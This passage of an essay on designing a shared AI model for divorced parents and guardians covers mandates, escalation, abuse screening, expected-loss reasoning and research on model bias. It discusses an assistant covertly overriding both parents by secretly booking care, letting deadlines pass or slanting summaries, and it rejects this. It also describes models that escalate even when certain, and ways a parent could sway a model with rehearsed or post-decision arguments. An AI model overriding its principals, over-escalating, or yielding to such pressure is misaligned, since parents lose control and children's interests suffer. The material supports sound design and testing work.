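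The assistant would also be easier to manipulate than Ruth. Ben could open a private account with the same chat model, try twenty versions of his argument and submit the one that wins most often. Ruth would hear his argument only once and might notice if it sounded rehearsed.

Parents' consent to an assistant's decisions is also weaker than their consent to a parenting coordinator's. Nebraska's sample order has parents initial each acknowledgment separately and confirm that they had a chance to ask a lawyer about it. Most people accept an app's terms without reading them, and a parent who did that hasn't knowingly agreed to let software overrule them.

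These objections are strongest when the assistant has to use judgment. If Ana and Ben write a test that depends on facts both can check, Ben has little to gain from clever wording, and both know what they have agreed to. The assistant is then mostly applying their own rule. But this also reduces the benefit of having the assistant decide. They could settle a disagreement about a swimming class by tossing a coin, which is free and even harder to manipulate, so the assistant's decision is worth having only if the facts give a better answer than chance.

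### A mandate for the swimming class

Suppose Mia spends alternate Saturdays with each parent and every Wednesday with Ana. Ana wants to move the class from Saturday morning to Wednesday afternoon. She and Ben could replace the coin toss in their set-up form with this mandate:

1. The assistant may choose between the two times that the parents propose for Mia's existing swimming class, once they have disagreed for seven days. It may not end the class, change the pool, raise the cost or alter when Mia is with each parent.
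2. It may move the class only if the pool agrees in writing to hold Mia's old place for four weeks.
3. It counts how many classes at each time over the next ten weeks clash with events in Mia's calendar. Only events entered at least two weeks before the disagreement count. The time with fewer clashes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.
4. Before deciding, it tells both parents in writing that it is about to do so, shows them the count and gives them 48 hours to correct it.
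5. It sends both parents the decision and the reasons at the same moment.
6. Either parent may object within seven days by replying "I object". A person whom both parents named when they signed then decides afresh within 14 days. The assistant's choice stands meanwhile. If that person doesn't decide in time, the class returns to its old slot.
7. Either parent may end the mandate for future disputes at any time. It expires after six months, or sooner if a court makes a new order or the company replaces the model.

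The old place has to remain available for longer than the objection process takes, or the right to object would be useless. The process takes 21 days, with seven to object and 14 to decide, which leaves a week to spare.

The expiry date is deliberately early because a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight with one the parents never agreed to. Even a parenting coordinator, who is a named person, has a limited term. Arizona appoints coordinators for one year unless the parents agree to more, and in British Columbia a coordinator's authority ends after two years, according to CLEBC's *Annotated Family Practice* (2026).

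In this case, three of the next ten Saturday classes clash with birthday parties and a family trip, and none of the Wednesday classes clash with anything. The assistant moves the class to Wednesday and tells both parents why. Ben objects because he used to watch Mia swim every other Saturday and won't be able to watch any of the Wednesday classes.

Ben's objection is a good one, but the test didn't cover it because nobody had thought to include it. The parents could add a rule about who gets to watch, but the next dispute would probably involve something else they had left out. A person can weigh Ben's objection against the three missed classes, and might suggest keeping Saturdays and finding replacements for those classes.

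### Why the vaccination falls outside it

The mandate covers only the swimming class, so the assistant can't use it to book a vaccination. A company might still be tempted to write a similar mandate for health. Some coordinators have powers that could arguably cover vaccination. The Illinois order in the Jones case covered "routine medical decisions", and a parent could describe a childhood vaccine as routine.

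However, the safeguards would fail. The vaccination can't be suspended for four weeks once Mia has had the injection, so Ben's right to object would be useless unless the assistant waited for the review to finish. In that case, the reviewer would be making the decision. Not booking the vaccine is easier to reverse, but if the mandate only allowed the assistant to refuse, Ben would have a veto.

A simple count also can't settle the dispute, because the parents disagree about risks, benefits and perhaps whose advice to trust. A current model may well summarize the medical evidence better than a family lawyer, but being right wouldn't give it the authority to decide, just as it wouldn't give Ana that authority.

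Once both parents agree to the vaccination, or a court with the power to order it does so, choosing between Tuesday and Thursday at the clinic is a scheduling question. The parents could write a mandate that lets the assistant choose the day, with a deadline so that neither parent can use the choice to delay the vaccination.

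## Protecting the dependent and treating both principals fairly

Most of the safeguards in the swimming mandate protect Ana and Ben from each other. Mia and Otto need protection too, sometimes from a choice that both of their principals support. To protect them, a designer has to know what counts as a good decision for each of them.

The law has two standards for making decisions on a dependent's behalf. Under *best interests*, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the dependent. Under *substituted judgment*, they choose what the dependent would have chosen.

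The best-interests standard applies to Mia because she is 9 and has no settled adult views to consult. Her wishes are evidence of what would be good for her, but they are not conclusive.

Otto does have such views, and in some states they come first. The Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* requires a guardian to make the decision the adult would probably make if able, based on the adult's past and current directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions. The guardian turns to the adult's best interests only if nobody can work out what the adult would choose, or if that choice would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or interests. The same order applies to choosing a home.

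Carla's main argument is that the care home is safer. In Washington, that would decide the matter only if living at home put Otto in unreasonable danger or his wishes could not be established. Otherwise she and Dev should be arguing about what Otto would want, and the assistant may have useful evidence because it handles his correspondence. If he wrote to his sister in 2019 that he never wanted to live among strangers, and told a carer last month that the evenings at home were lonely, both remarks count as evidence. The assistant should search with terms both guardians have approved and show both of them the full messages with dates.

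A company could go further and have the model predict Otto's choice. Carla and Dev might then treat the prediction as his answer, even though it is a guess based on messages about other things and they can still ask him.

### Otto's part in the decision

Guardianship law now often requires guardians to consult the adult in their care. *Relating to the uniform guardianship, conservatorship, and other protective arrangements act* (2023), a Hawaii House of Representatives bill to adopt the uniform act, would require guardians to visit regularly, identify the adult's values and involve the adult in decisions about care, housing and social life as far as is reasonably feasible. Guardians can also leave some decisions to the adult. Otto might choose his carer's visiting hours even if his children have to choose where he lives.

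The act also limits when guardians can permanently move someone to a nursing home or another facility that restricts residents' ability to leave or have visitors. They can do so only if the move is in the plan they filed with the court, the court authorizes it, or they give the adult and certain others at least 14 days' notice and receive no objection. Similar conditions apply to selling the adult's home.

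Where this text is law, Carla and Dev can't complete such a move just by agreeing to it. If they agree on Monday and the care home wants Otto on Friday, the assistant should check for a plan or a court order, and if there is neither, it should not confirm the date. An email to an inbox that Carla reads for him wouldn't count as notice, so somebody has to sit down with Otto and explain the move. The assistant can print the notice in large type and record his reply in his own words, but it shouldn't judge whether he understood.

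### Hearing a child without making her choose

Children have a similar right under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States hasn't ratified the convention, so it doesn't bind anyone in Iowa, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *The right of the child to be heard* (2009) is a careful guide to listening to a child. The committee sets no minimum age. It says adults should weigh the child's views according to her maturity as well as her age, protect her from pressure, interview her no more often than necessary, and let her decline to speak.

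According to *New research reveals the children with 'no voice' in the family courts* (2024), almost half the children in family court cases in England and Wales had no voice in them. Adults can listen to children without handing them the decision. Cashmore and Parkinson (2009), in *Children's participation in family law disputes*, found that children generally wanted adults to take their views seriously but didn't want to decide where they would live.

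Parenting coordinators differ on whether to meet the child. Yasenik, Graham and Fieldstone, in *Child Voice in Parenting Coordination*, asked 372 coordinators about their practice, and 92 replied. Of these, 31% always or usually included children, 36% sometimes did, and 33% rarely or never did. Only 44% had specific training in including children.

If Ana and Ben wanted Mia heard, their coordinator, Ruth, could meet her, or a child consultant could interview her, as in the Indiana mediation trial, and report her thoughts without interpreting or arguing for them. The parents would agree to this in Ruth's contract or in a later written request. Mia would have the final say on whether to take part. If one parent objected, Ruth might do best to ask the court. Mia would typically have at least two meetings, and each parent would bring her to one, so that neither controlled both journeys.

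Afterwards the consultant asks Mia what her parents may hear. The amount of detail also depends on how ready the less receptive parent is to listen. The consultant might tell them only that the arguments about school upset her or, if she agrees, repeat her exact words. Yasenik and colleagues treat the risk that a parent will punish a child for speaking as a reason not to meet that child.

Even a careful interview can draw a child into the dispute. *Children and divorce* (Lie Ken Jie, Yramategui and Huang, 2025) reviewed 13 publications and found children who felt obliged to choose a side, or felt like a "messenger" or "pawn". Warshak, in *Payoffs and Pitfalls of Listening to Children*, argues that most procedures for asking children their preferences don't reliably reveal their best interests and give them a forum for taking sides. Parents may also coach their children. In *Court-appointed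 expert consultation in Italy*, some parents accused the other parent of telling the children what to say to the judge, though these were one side's accounts.

A child can feel pressure to please a parent even when nobody coaches her. In *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research*, a 12-year-old described agreeing to take part in a study partly because refusing would have upset her mother. Mia's parents want opposite answers, so whatever she said would disappoint one of them.

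There is too little research on hearing children in parenting coordination to show how much it helps. Yasenik and colleagues found one exploratory study, with six children. But Warshak mainly objects to asking children for a preference, which a consultant doesn't have to do. Mia could talk about the best and worst parts of her school day, what she does after school and how she feels about long bus rides, without being asked which school she wants.

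### Should the assistant ask Mia?

The argument for having the assistant ask Mia is that she already uses it, it's free, and she might tell it things she wouldn't tell a stranger in an office. If nobody would ask her otherwise, an imperfect conversation might seem better than none.

The assistant still shouldn't ask her about a question Ana and Ben dispute. It works for both of them, she wants their approval, and one of them may be sitting beside her. It can't see her face, and it can't reliably tell her own view from one she has heard at home. If it asked her at Ana's on Monday and she agreed with Ana, Ben would want it to ask again at his house on Thursday.

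The assistant can ask Mia about things her parents have agreed to leave to her, such as whether she wants goggles or a new towel for swimming. For the school decision, it should add a line to the mediator's one-page account saying who will listen to Mia and when. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) have the mediator raise the options for a child's input with the parents and explain that the child does not decide.

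Mia may tell the assistant, without being asked, that she doesn't want to change schools, and ask it not to tell her father. The assistant shouldn't question her further or send the message to Ana, even though Ana would find it very useful. It should tell Mia that choosing a school is a job for grown-ups, that she hasn't done anything wrong, and that she could talk to her teacher or the school counselor.

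The assistant also mustn't promise Mia confidentiality it can't guarantee. Guideline V of the AFCC's 2019 guidelines for parenting coordination requires coordinators to explain the limits of confidentiality to children in age-appropriate language before the process starts. Mia should likewise know who can read her messages before she writes any. The safest setting prevents either parent from searching her chats for evidence.

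### Emergencies, suspected abuse and protective orders

Some situations override what both principals have told the assistant.

Suppose Mia has a severe allergic reaction at Ana's, and Ben has a standing instruction that the assistant must not arrange medical care without him. The assistant should help Ana call an ambulance, show her Mia's list of allergies and medicines, and alert Ben at once. The paramedics and doctors decide on treatment. Ben's instruction applies again once the emergency is over, so the assistant should not arrange an appointment with an allergist for next month without him.

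Under the uniform act, a court can appoint an emergency guardian for an adult for up to 60 days, with one extension of the same length. The court must first find that no one else appears to have both the authority and the willingness to act. Carla and Dev have both, so their disagreement alone probably wouldn't justify an emergency appointment. If Otto's children disagree about the care home, they should go back to court through the ordinary process. The assistant should help whoever is with Otto call an ambulance if he collapses.

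**Suspected abuse.** Guideline V requires a parenting coordinator who believes a child is at risk to report it to the authorities. An assistant that did this automatically would make many false reports. Suppose that in one month the messages of one family in 1,000 show real abuse, and that the assistant catches 95% of these families and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 1,000 families, it would flag about 11, only one of them correctly. An investigation can frighten a child, and one based on a false report could do lasting damage to a family.

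Ignoring the flags would be worse for the child in the real case, so the company needs trained staff who read flagged messages the same day and decide whether to report. If Ana says she suspects abuse, the assistant gives her the number for child protective services, keeps the original messages and doesn't tell the person she suspects. If Mia describes being hurt, it tells her how to get help now and alerts the staff. It doesn't interview her, because clumsy questions could distress her and damage later evidence. People with the training and legal power should decide whether abuse happened and where Mia sleeps that night.

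Under the uniform act, a court must hold a hearing if a communication from Otto, or from anyone interested in his welfare, supports a reasonable belief that removing a guardian may be appropriate. A letter could be enough, and the assistant should help him write one if he asks, without copying in Carla or Dev.

Without a court order, guardians can restrict a person's visits and calls to Otto only if they have good cause to believe that person poses a risk of significant harm. Even then, they can restrict a relative or existing friend for no more than seven business days. If Carla and Dev both ask the assistant to block calls from Otto's sister, it should ask for the order or the reason, and end any block without an order within seven business days.

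**Protective orders** outrank both principals' instructions. If an order bars Ben from contacting Ana, the assistant stops passing his messages to her unless the order makes an exception, such as for messages about Mia. Ana can't waive the order by telling the assistant that one message would be fine. If the wording is unclear, the assistant holds the message and leaves the interpretation to a lawyer or the court.

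### When both guardians agree and the assistant doesn't

Suppose Ana and Ben settle their dispute by agreeing not to vaccinate Mia. The assistant may have good medical grounds to think they're wrong.

There is a serious argument for letting the assistant step in. Mia can't hire a lawyer, and the assistant, which has read every message, may be the only one outside the family that knows what her parents decided. Human professionals don't go along with everything either. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts advises mediators to consider suspending or ending a mediation when the parties are about to make an agreement that looks unconscionable or unsafe.

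But a mediator who stops can't impose a different agreement, and the assistant should have the same limit. It may decline to help if it tells both principals, and it may suggest that they talk to Mia's doctor. It must not secretly book the vaccination, quietly let a deadline pass, or slant its summaries until they change their minds. Slanted summaries are probably the most likely of these and the hardest to catch.

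The Washington statute forbids even a court-appointed guardian to replace the adult's values, opinions or beliefs with the guardian's own. An assistant has a weaker claim to do so, since no court appointed it. Its mistakes would also affect more people. A guardian who is wrong about care homes harms one person, but a model that gives too much weight to safety and too little to familiar surroundings would push every household that used it in the same direction.

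Because of this limit, a child or an old man will sometimes be worse off when the assistant is right and nobody else notices. Refusal and the abuse procedure deal with the worst cases. If Carla and Dev tell the assistant to order twice Otto's prescribed dose of a sedative so that he sleeps through the evening, it should refuse and alert the company's staff, because any competent pharmacist would refuse too. But if they choose a care home that the assistant rates as mediocre, and they have followed the rules on notice, it should send the acceptance.

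### Impartial between the parents, but not neutral about Mia

Under Guideline II of the AFCC's coordination guidelines, a parenting coordinator stays impartial between the parents but is not neutral about the child. The court rule *Responsibilities of Parenting Coordinator* (2025) makes these guidelines binding in Ohio.

An impartial assistant offers Ana and Ben the same help, sends them the same notices at the same time and asks each for the same proof. Impartiality doesn't require that they win equally often, so Ben's losing the last three disputes is no reason to decide the fourth in his favor.

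Because the assistant is not neutral about Mia, it should mention facts that matter to her even when they help one parent's case. If the new school's bus would leave her waiting alone in the dark for 40 minutes, the assistant should tell both parents. Ben, who wants the transfer, may see this as bias, but it is fair if the assistant would have told them the same thing had Ana wanted it instead.

Private messages make impartiality harder, and family professionals follow two different rules about them. Mediators keep what they hear confidential, with exceptions such as threats of harm. *Parenting Coordination and Confidentiality* (Carter and Frenkel, 2020) explains that in most places what parents tell a coordinator is not confidential, and Guideline V takes the same approach. A shared assistant needs enough confidentiality that Ana can safely say she is afraid of Ben, but not so much that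 she can influence decisions about Mia without his knowing.

A workable rule is that either principal can use a private message to limit what they themselves agree to or reveal, but not to reduce the other principal's rights. The table applies this to Ana's messages, and the same rules apply to Ben's.

| Ana writes privately | What changes | What Ben is told |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't agree to the transfer." | The assistant holds the form | That she objects, straight away |
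| "Help me word my reasons." | Nothing about Mia | Nothing, but he can get the same help |
| "The school has moved the deadline." | Nothing until the school confirms it | The new date and where it came from |
| "Hide my address and my own calendar from him." | The assistant hides them at once, without asking for proof | Nothing |
| "Stop showing him Mia's medical records." | Nothing without a court order | Nothing, unless an order changes his access |
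| "I'm afraid of him." | Joint discussion and mediation stop, and trained staff contact her | That the joint steps are on hold, without the reason |

Ana needs proof to cut off Ben's access to Mia's medical records, because the custody order gives him the right to see them. She can hide her own calendar from him without proof, because he had no right to see it.

Under Guideline X, on communication and records, coordinators consider the safety of parents and children when deciding what to pass on. The assistant should therefore keep two records. The first is a log, visible to both parents, of everything it did about Mia, with dates and the name of whoever asked. The second holds safety messages, and only trained staff can open it. Because models are more likely to reveal secrets in longer conversations, the model that answers Ben should have no access to the second record, whatever its instructions.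 The company should also tell both parents when they sign up that a court may order it to hand over either record.

### Ben's questions about Ana

Suppose that over three weeks Ben starts asking the assistant questions such as whether Ana is home when Mia gets back from swimming, which address the taxi went to on Friday, and who else is coming to the school play. Each question has an innocent explanation. In the same period he sends 41 requests to change when Mia moves between their homes. Ana refuses the first 30 and accepts the other 11, mostly late at night and within two minutes.

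This could be poor planning by an anxious father, or it could be *coercive control*, which the California Legislature's *Connected devices* (2025) defines as a pattern of behavior that unreasonably interferes with someone's free will and personal liberty. Its examples include monitoring a person's movements and communications. The difference matters because, according to *Parenting Coordination In Cases Involving Intimate Partner Violence* (Drozd, Deutsch and Donner, 2020), parenting coordination can help some families in which arguments have turned aggressive, but is very probably incompatible with coercive control.

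Some protections work without anyone deciding which it is, because they apply to both parents from the first day:

- The assistant answers questions about Mia, not about the other parent. Ben can learn that an approved adult will collect her at 3:30, but not where Ana is at 3:30.
- Each parent can have one open request on the same subject. Once the other has refused, it stays refused for a month unless the facts change.
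- A yes sent between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. doesn't count until the parent confirms it the next day, except in an emergency.

These limits would have kept most of the 41 requests from reaching Ana, but somebody still has to ask her to find out whether she feels free to say no.

The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts requires mediators to screen each party separately and confidentially for domestic abuse, including coercive control, before asking for consent to mediate. Mediators must also keep watching for abuse afterwards. Drozd and colleagues want coordinators to screen before the parents sign anything. Yasenik and colleagues cite Guidelines X and XIII to support a continuing duty to watch for risks to the process.

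The company's staff should speak to Ana and Ben separately before opening a shared account. They should then send each parent the same short, private check-in every month, asking whether they can refuse the other's requests without worrying about what will happen. Because both parents always get it, Ben can't infer from receiving it that anyone has raised a concern. Ana's goes to a number or address that she gave the staff privately, since Ben may know the password to her usual email.

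If Ana answers that she can't refuse, a trained person calls her at a time she has said is safe. The assistant doesn't confront Ben or say it has noticed a pattern. Mediation is ruled out, and any decision that needs both parents goes to lawyers or a court. The caller should also ask Ana whether ending the shared account now would put her in more danger, because Ben will notice when it stops working. She may want to talk to a domestic violence advocate and choose for herself which day to end it.

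California's statute gives some guidance on how to end access. Its requirements have applied since January 1, 2026, according to Local News Matters. A company that receives a complete request has two business days to cut an abuser's access to a connected device or its account, or to explain how to reset the device. It can't charge a fee, require another account holder's approval or notify the abuser. The survivor needs evidence, such as a protective order, a police report or a signed statement from a social worker, but not a conviction. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* describes the company's version of the procedure.

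The law is a poor fit for a shared assistant. It defines a *connected device* as a physical object, so it could cover a speaker in Ana's kitchen but might not cover an app on two phones. The survivor must also show that she alone has the right to possess or control the device, which is hard when both parents signed up for the service. The law also doesn't apply in Iowa, where Ana lives.

The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 is a better model. As the California Assembly summarizes it, phone companies must separate a survivor's line, and the lines of people in her care, from a contract she shares with an abuser. A company could divide a shared assistant in the same way. Each parent would get a new account with a copy of Mia's records and upcoming appointments, except anything that a court order withholds or that would reveal where the other parent lives. The company would close the old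 account and remove its links to both parents' calendars and devices.

Either parent should be able to ask for this at any time without giving a reason, just as either party can leave mediation. The company should do it without being asked if a court order makes sharing unlawful, or if one parent keeps trying to get the other's location after the assistant has refused. In the second case, its staff should speak to the parent at risk first.

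Ana could also abuse the procedure by claiming to be afraid just to shut Ben out. She would gain little, because closing the account isn't a finding against him and doesn't affect his custody rights. He can still phone the clinic, log in to the school portal and refuse to sign the transfer form. She would have to persuade a judge to take any of that away from him.

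## Comparing the three responses and testing an assistant

A designer has to decide in advance which kinds of dispute call for acting under a default rule, which for abstaining and which for escalating. One way is to compare the *expected loss* of each response, meaning the harm it could do to the dependent multiplied by the chance of that harm. This only helps where the assistant has authority for all three. If the law requires both parents to agree to a school transfer and Ana refuses, the assistant isn't entitled to send the form, even if sending it has the lowest expected loss.

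### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben are still writing their set-up form and want to choose a response for future school transfers. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed transfer is right for Mia, and say it is 0.6. All the numbers here are hypothetical. A transfer that turns out to be wrong costs Mia 10 units of harm. Missing a transfer that would have been right costs 4, because she may get another chance next year. Escalating costs 1 in delay, fees and strain, and the arbiter still reaches the wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected losses are:

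- Act: (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4.0
- Wait: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4
- Escalate: 1 + 0.1 × (4.0 + 2.4) = 1.64

The arbiter can approve a bad transfer or refuse a good one, so the loss from escalating includes a tenth of the loss from each of the other two responses. Escalating has the lowest loss here, but changing a single loss value is enough to make another response better.

| Case | Act | Wait | Escalate | Lowest loss |
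|---|---|---|---|---|
| School transfer | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.64 | Escalate |
| The act is easy to undo (a wrong act costs 2) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.32 | Act |
| Delay does little harm (a wrong omission costs 0.5) | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.43 | Wait |

A change to the swimming class is easy to undo. A short delay to a vaccination usually does little harm if there is no outbreak nearby, but the harm can build up. If each week without the vaccine adds 0.5 to the harm of a wrong omission, waiting is still slightly better after five weeks (1.50 against 1.55 for escalation), but escalation is better after six (1.58 against 1.80). If neither parent is likely to give way, there is no point in waiting six weeks before escalating.

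The result also depends on *p*. For the school transfer, the loss from escalating is 1 + 0.1 × [10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*], which simplifies to 2 − 0.6*p*. The loss from waiting is 4*p*, and the loss from acting is 10 − 10*p*. Escalating therefore has the lowest loss when *p* is between about 0.43 and 0.85. Waiting has the lowest loss below that range, and acting has the lowest loss above it.

The range in which escalation is the best response shrinks as the arbiter makes more errors. At an error rate of 30%, escalation is best only between about 0.69 and 0.73, and at 33% it is never best.

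### Whose estimate of *p*?

The main weakness of this method is that Ana and Ben disagree about *p* itself. Ben might put it at 0.95 and Ana at 0.2. With Ben's estimate, acting has the lowest loss (0.5, against 1.43 for escalating and 3.8 for waiting). With Ana's estimate, waiting has the lowest loss (0.8, against 1.88 for escalating and 8.0 for acting). Each person's estimate favors the response they already wanted. If the assistant uses its own estimate of 0.9, it sides with Ben, though the arithmetic makes this harder to see.

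Averaging the two estimates rewards exaggeration, even though it looks fairer. If Ben says 0.75 and Ana says 0.2, the average is 0.475 and the assistant escalates. Ana can then claim 0.05 instead, which lowers the average to 0.4, and the assistant waits.

Averaging two people's beliefs can also make an assistant miss an agreement that both would prefer. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the whole cake goes to whoever guesses the color correctly, each expects 27, more than the 20 from splitting it. A machine that averaged their beliefs would assign each color a 50% chance and split the cake. The agreement about the reading program's teacher works the same way, but it is acceptable only if Mia would be all right whoever won.

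A designer can get further by asking how much the answer changes over a plausible range of *p*. Suppose all anyone can say is that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Acting is best throughout that range when the act is easy to undo, and waiting is best throughout when delay does little harm, so nobody needs a better estimate. For the school transfer, each of the three responses is best somewhere in the range. But the cost of choosing wrongly is very uneven:

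| School transfer | Act | Wait | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.76 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.46 |

Escalating is never more than 0.46 worse than the best response, whereas acting can be 4.4 worse and waiting 2.6 worse. I think this is the method's best argument for escalating serious disputes, because nobody has to decide which parent's estimate is right. It still depends on how bad each outcome is assumed to be, which the parents may also dispute.

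### What the calculation leaves out

This comparison leaves out the parents' trust in the assistant. Suppose that each time the assistant overrides a parent on a small matter, there is a 5% chance that the parent stops using it, and that losing the shared calendar would mean a loss of 20 for Mia. This adds 1 to the loss from acting. For an act that is easy to undo, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.8, so escalation, with a loss of 1.32, becomes the better choice, provided that the parent would accept the arbiter's answer.

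The calculation also treats each dispute in isolation. If the assistant finds Ana slightly more convincing in 20 small disputes over a year, each decision could have the lowest expected loss for Mia, but together they would leave Ben with no say. Parents also learn from earlier decisions which arguments persuade the assistant.

The calculation also leaves out the advantage a parent gains by instructing the assistant first. The assistant can remove this advantage by notifying both parents of a joint decision before it calculates anything.

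### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have long studied when a machine should answer and when it should pass a case to someone else. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the work back to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's errors and its refusals to answer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that a model should take into account the errors and biases of the person who receives the case, as well as its own confidence. They called this *learning to defer*. In one of their methods, the model answers when its score is below a lower cut-off or above an upper one and passes on the cases in between, much as the assistant would with cut-offs at 0.43 and 0.85. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses examples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier together with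 a "rejector", which chooses the cases to hand over.

This research fits the family case badly in one respect, because authority matters in Mia's case as well as accuracy. Madras and colleagues describe a model that is unsure about a rare form of melanoma and a doctor who is even less accurate at detecting it. They conclude that it may be better for the model to make the prediction itself, which makes sense when accuracy is the only question.

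The training also requires correct answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, used recorded human choices, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. They gave eight models the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, prompted them for a prediction, and then prompted them to either act on it or escalate. In their theory, a model should act when the chance that its prediction is right exceeds 1 minus the penalty for escalating divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for escalating, the threshold is 75%.

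The models' actual thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting when its chance of being right reached about 53%. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated threshold was above 100%, so it would tend to escalate even when it was certain to be right. Stating the costs and having the model reason for longer raised the share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini, and from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. After extra training, the Qwen model's score was almost perfect. But when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

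Nobody can give Ana and Ben's assistant an accuracy figure for Mia's school transfer. The right answer in these experiments was also a single human choice, but Ana and Ben have chosen differently. A company should therefore set the response to each kind of dispute in ordinary software rather than ask the model to work out a threshold during an argument.

### Do models judge two people fairly?

Even an assistant that never names a winner may have to judge between the parents, for example when it decides whether an objection raises a new fact. Recent experiments found that models' judgments can change with the order of the arguments, the sex of the people involved, and who is asking.

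In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 hard appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model and its settings. Of the 20 set-ups, three significantly favored the party presented first and five significantly favored the party presented second.

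A balanced average can hide inconsistent answers. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, chose the first party 51% of the time, but reversing the order of the parties changed its answer in 58% of trials, so it was close to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, changing its answer in 11% of trials, which is still a lot if the decision is where a child goes to school.

Human judges have the same weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments in which people judging debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they were wrong nearly half the time, far above the 33% error rate at which escalation stopped being worthwhile in the school example. Most of those debates included arguments designed to exploit the judges' biases, and a family judge who hears evidence should do better. Still,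 a coin toss should decide whose statement comes first on the page sent to the arbiter.

**Sex.** The study closest to Ana and Ben's situation comes from Czech family law. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to divide parenting time after a divorce. It gave the same problem, such as heavy drinking or violence toward the other parent, to the father, Adam, in some runs and to the mother, Eve, in others. Averaged over nine problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam 31% of parenting time when the problem was his and Eve 49% when it was hers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 25% and 33%. The gaps for GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 were only 3 to 4 percentage points.

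Sex doesn't explain all of this. When a parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Claude Haiku gave Adam 29% and Eve 70%. It still gave 34% and 65% when they were called Parent1 and Parent2. Eve had taken the parental leave and earned less, and Adam always came first in the story, so either those facts or the order could account for most of the gap.

When one parent was violent toward the other, the violent parent's share was nearly equal under the two neutral labels (29% and 30%), but with names it was 27% for Adam and 68% for Eve. This gap may come from some answers recording the wrong parent's share, rather than from bias. If the model had given a violent Eve 32% and Adam the other 68%, it would have treated the two much alike. The final dataset omits most of the models' full answers, so this is hard to check. Harašta and colleagues call the results preliminary and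 ran no significance tests.

Better-controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator admits to bad behavior and asks for advice. Each had two versions that differed only in the narrator's sex and, for couples, the partner's. Across ten models, men in intimate conflicts received full blame about 23 percentage points more often than women who had done the same thing. In public conflicts, such as disputes at work, the gap was about 6 points. Another model scored the answers, and each scenario gave only one side of the story. An earlier study of couples' disagreements, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), found that models favored women most, followed by people with gender-neutral names, then men.

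A sycophantic model tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. Klem and Peters (2026) tested this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict had two versions, one from each person's point of view. The table shows how often a model told both people that they weren't at fault, through the developer interface and in the consumer app.

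| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

An assistant that did this in private chats would tell Ana that Ben was being unreasonable and tell Ben the same about Ana. Both would then have less reason to give way. The assistant's personality matters too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a deliberately sycophantic persona cleared both sides of blame in 998 of 1,591 conflicts (63%).

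Arguing with a model after it has answered can also change its decision. Suttle and Lillis gave models a one-sided argument against their original decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it was given the case afresh with that argument, and in 55% when a user's argument came after its own earlier answer. GPT-5.1 showed no such effect (17% and 11%). With some models, then, Ben could gain a lot by arguing with the assistant in private after it had decided.

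### Swap tests

An assessor can look for these faults by writing a dispute, changing one detail that shouldn't matter, and comparing what the assistant does in each version. Some details should affect its behavior, so the assessor has to write down the expected difference beforehand.

| Change | What must stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names Ana and Ben | Every action and notice | Only the names |
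| Make the mother the father and the father the mother | Every action and notice | Only the words for each parent |
| Have Ben write first instead of Ana | Every action and notice | Nothing |
| Start with Mia at the new school | The notices, requests for time and next steps | Which school she attends if nobody acts |
| Move the deadline from Friday to two months away | Who may decide | The dates of reminders and next steps |
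| Add 20 angry messages from one parent | Who may decide and what the assistant does about Mia | The tone of its replies |
| Add a false claim that a judge has given one parent the decision | The record of authority | The assistant asks for the order |
| Attach a genuine order to the same claim | The other parent's remaining rights | The record of authority |

The table row about Mia starting at the new school tests whether the assistant's help depends on which parent wants the change. An assistant that asks the school for more time when Ben wants a transfer, but not when Ana does, treats them unequally even if it sends neither parent's transfer request.

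The genuine order tests whether an assistant refuses everything. A model could resist all the false claims in the privacy tests by Yang and colleagues by never believing anyone. The set also needs disputes that end in agreement, and everyday decisions that one parent can make alone, because an assistant that never acts would be useless but still pass most of the swaps.

The assessor should also test these changes in combination. If a model favors mothers and also favors whoever writes first, the two faults can cancel out when the father always writes first. The assessor can separate the two effects by using four versions of each dispute, covering both sexes in both orders.

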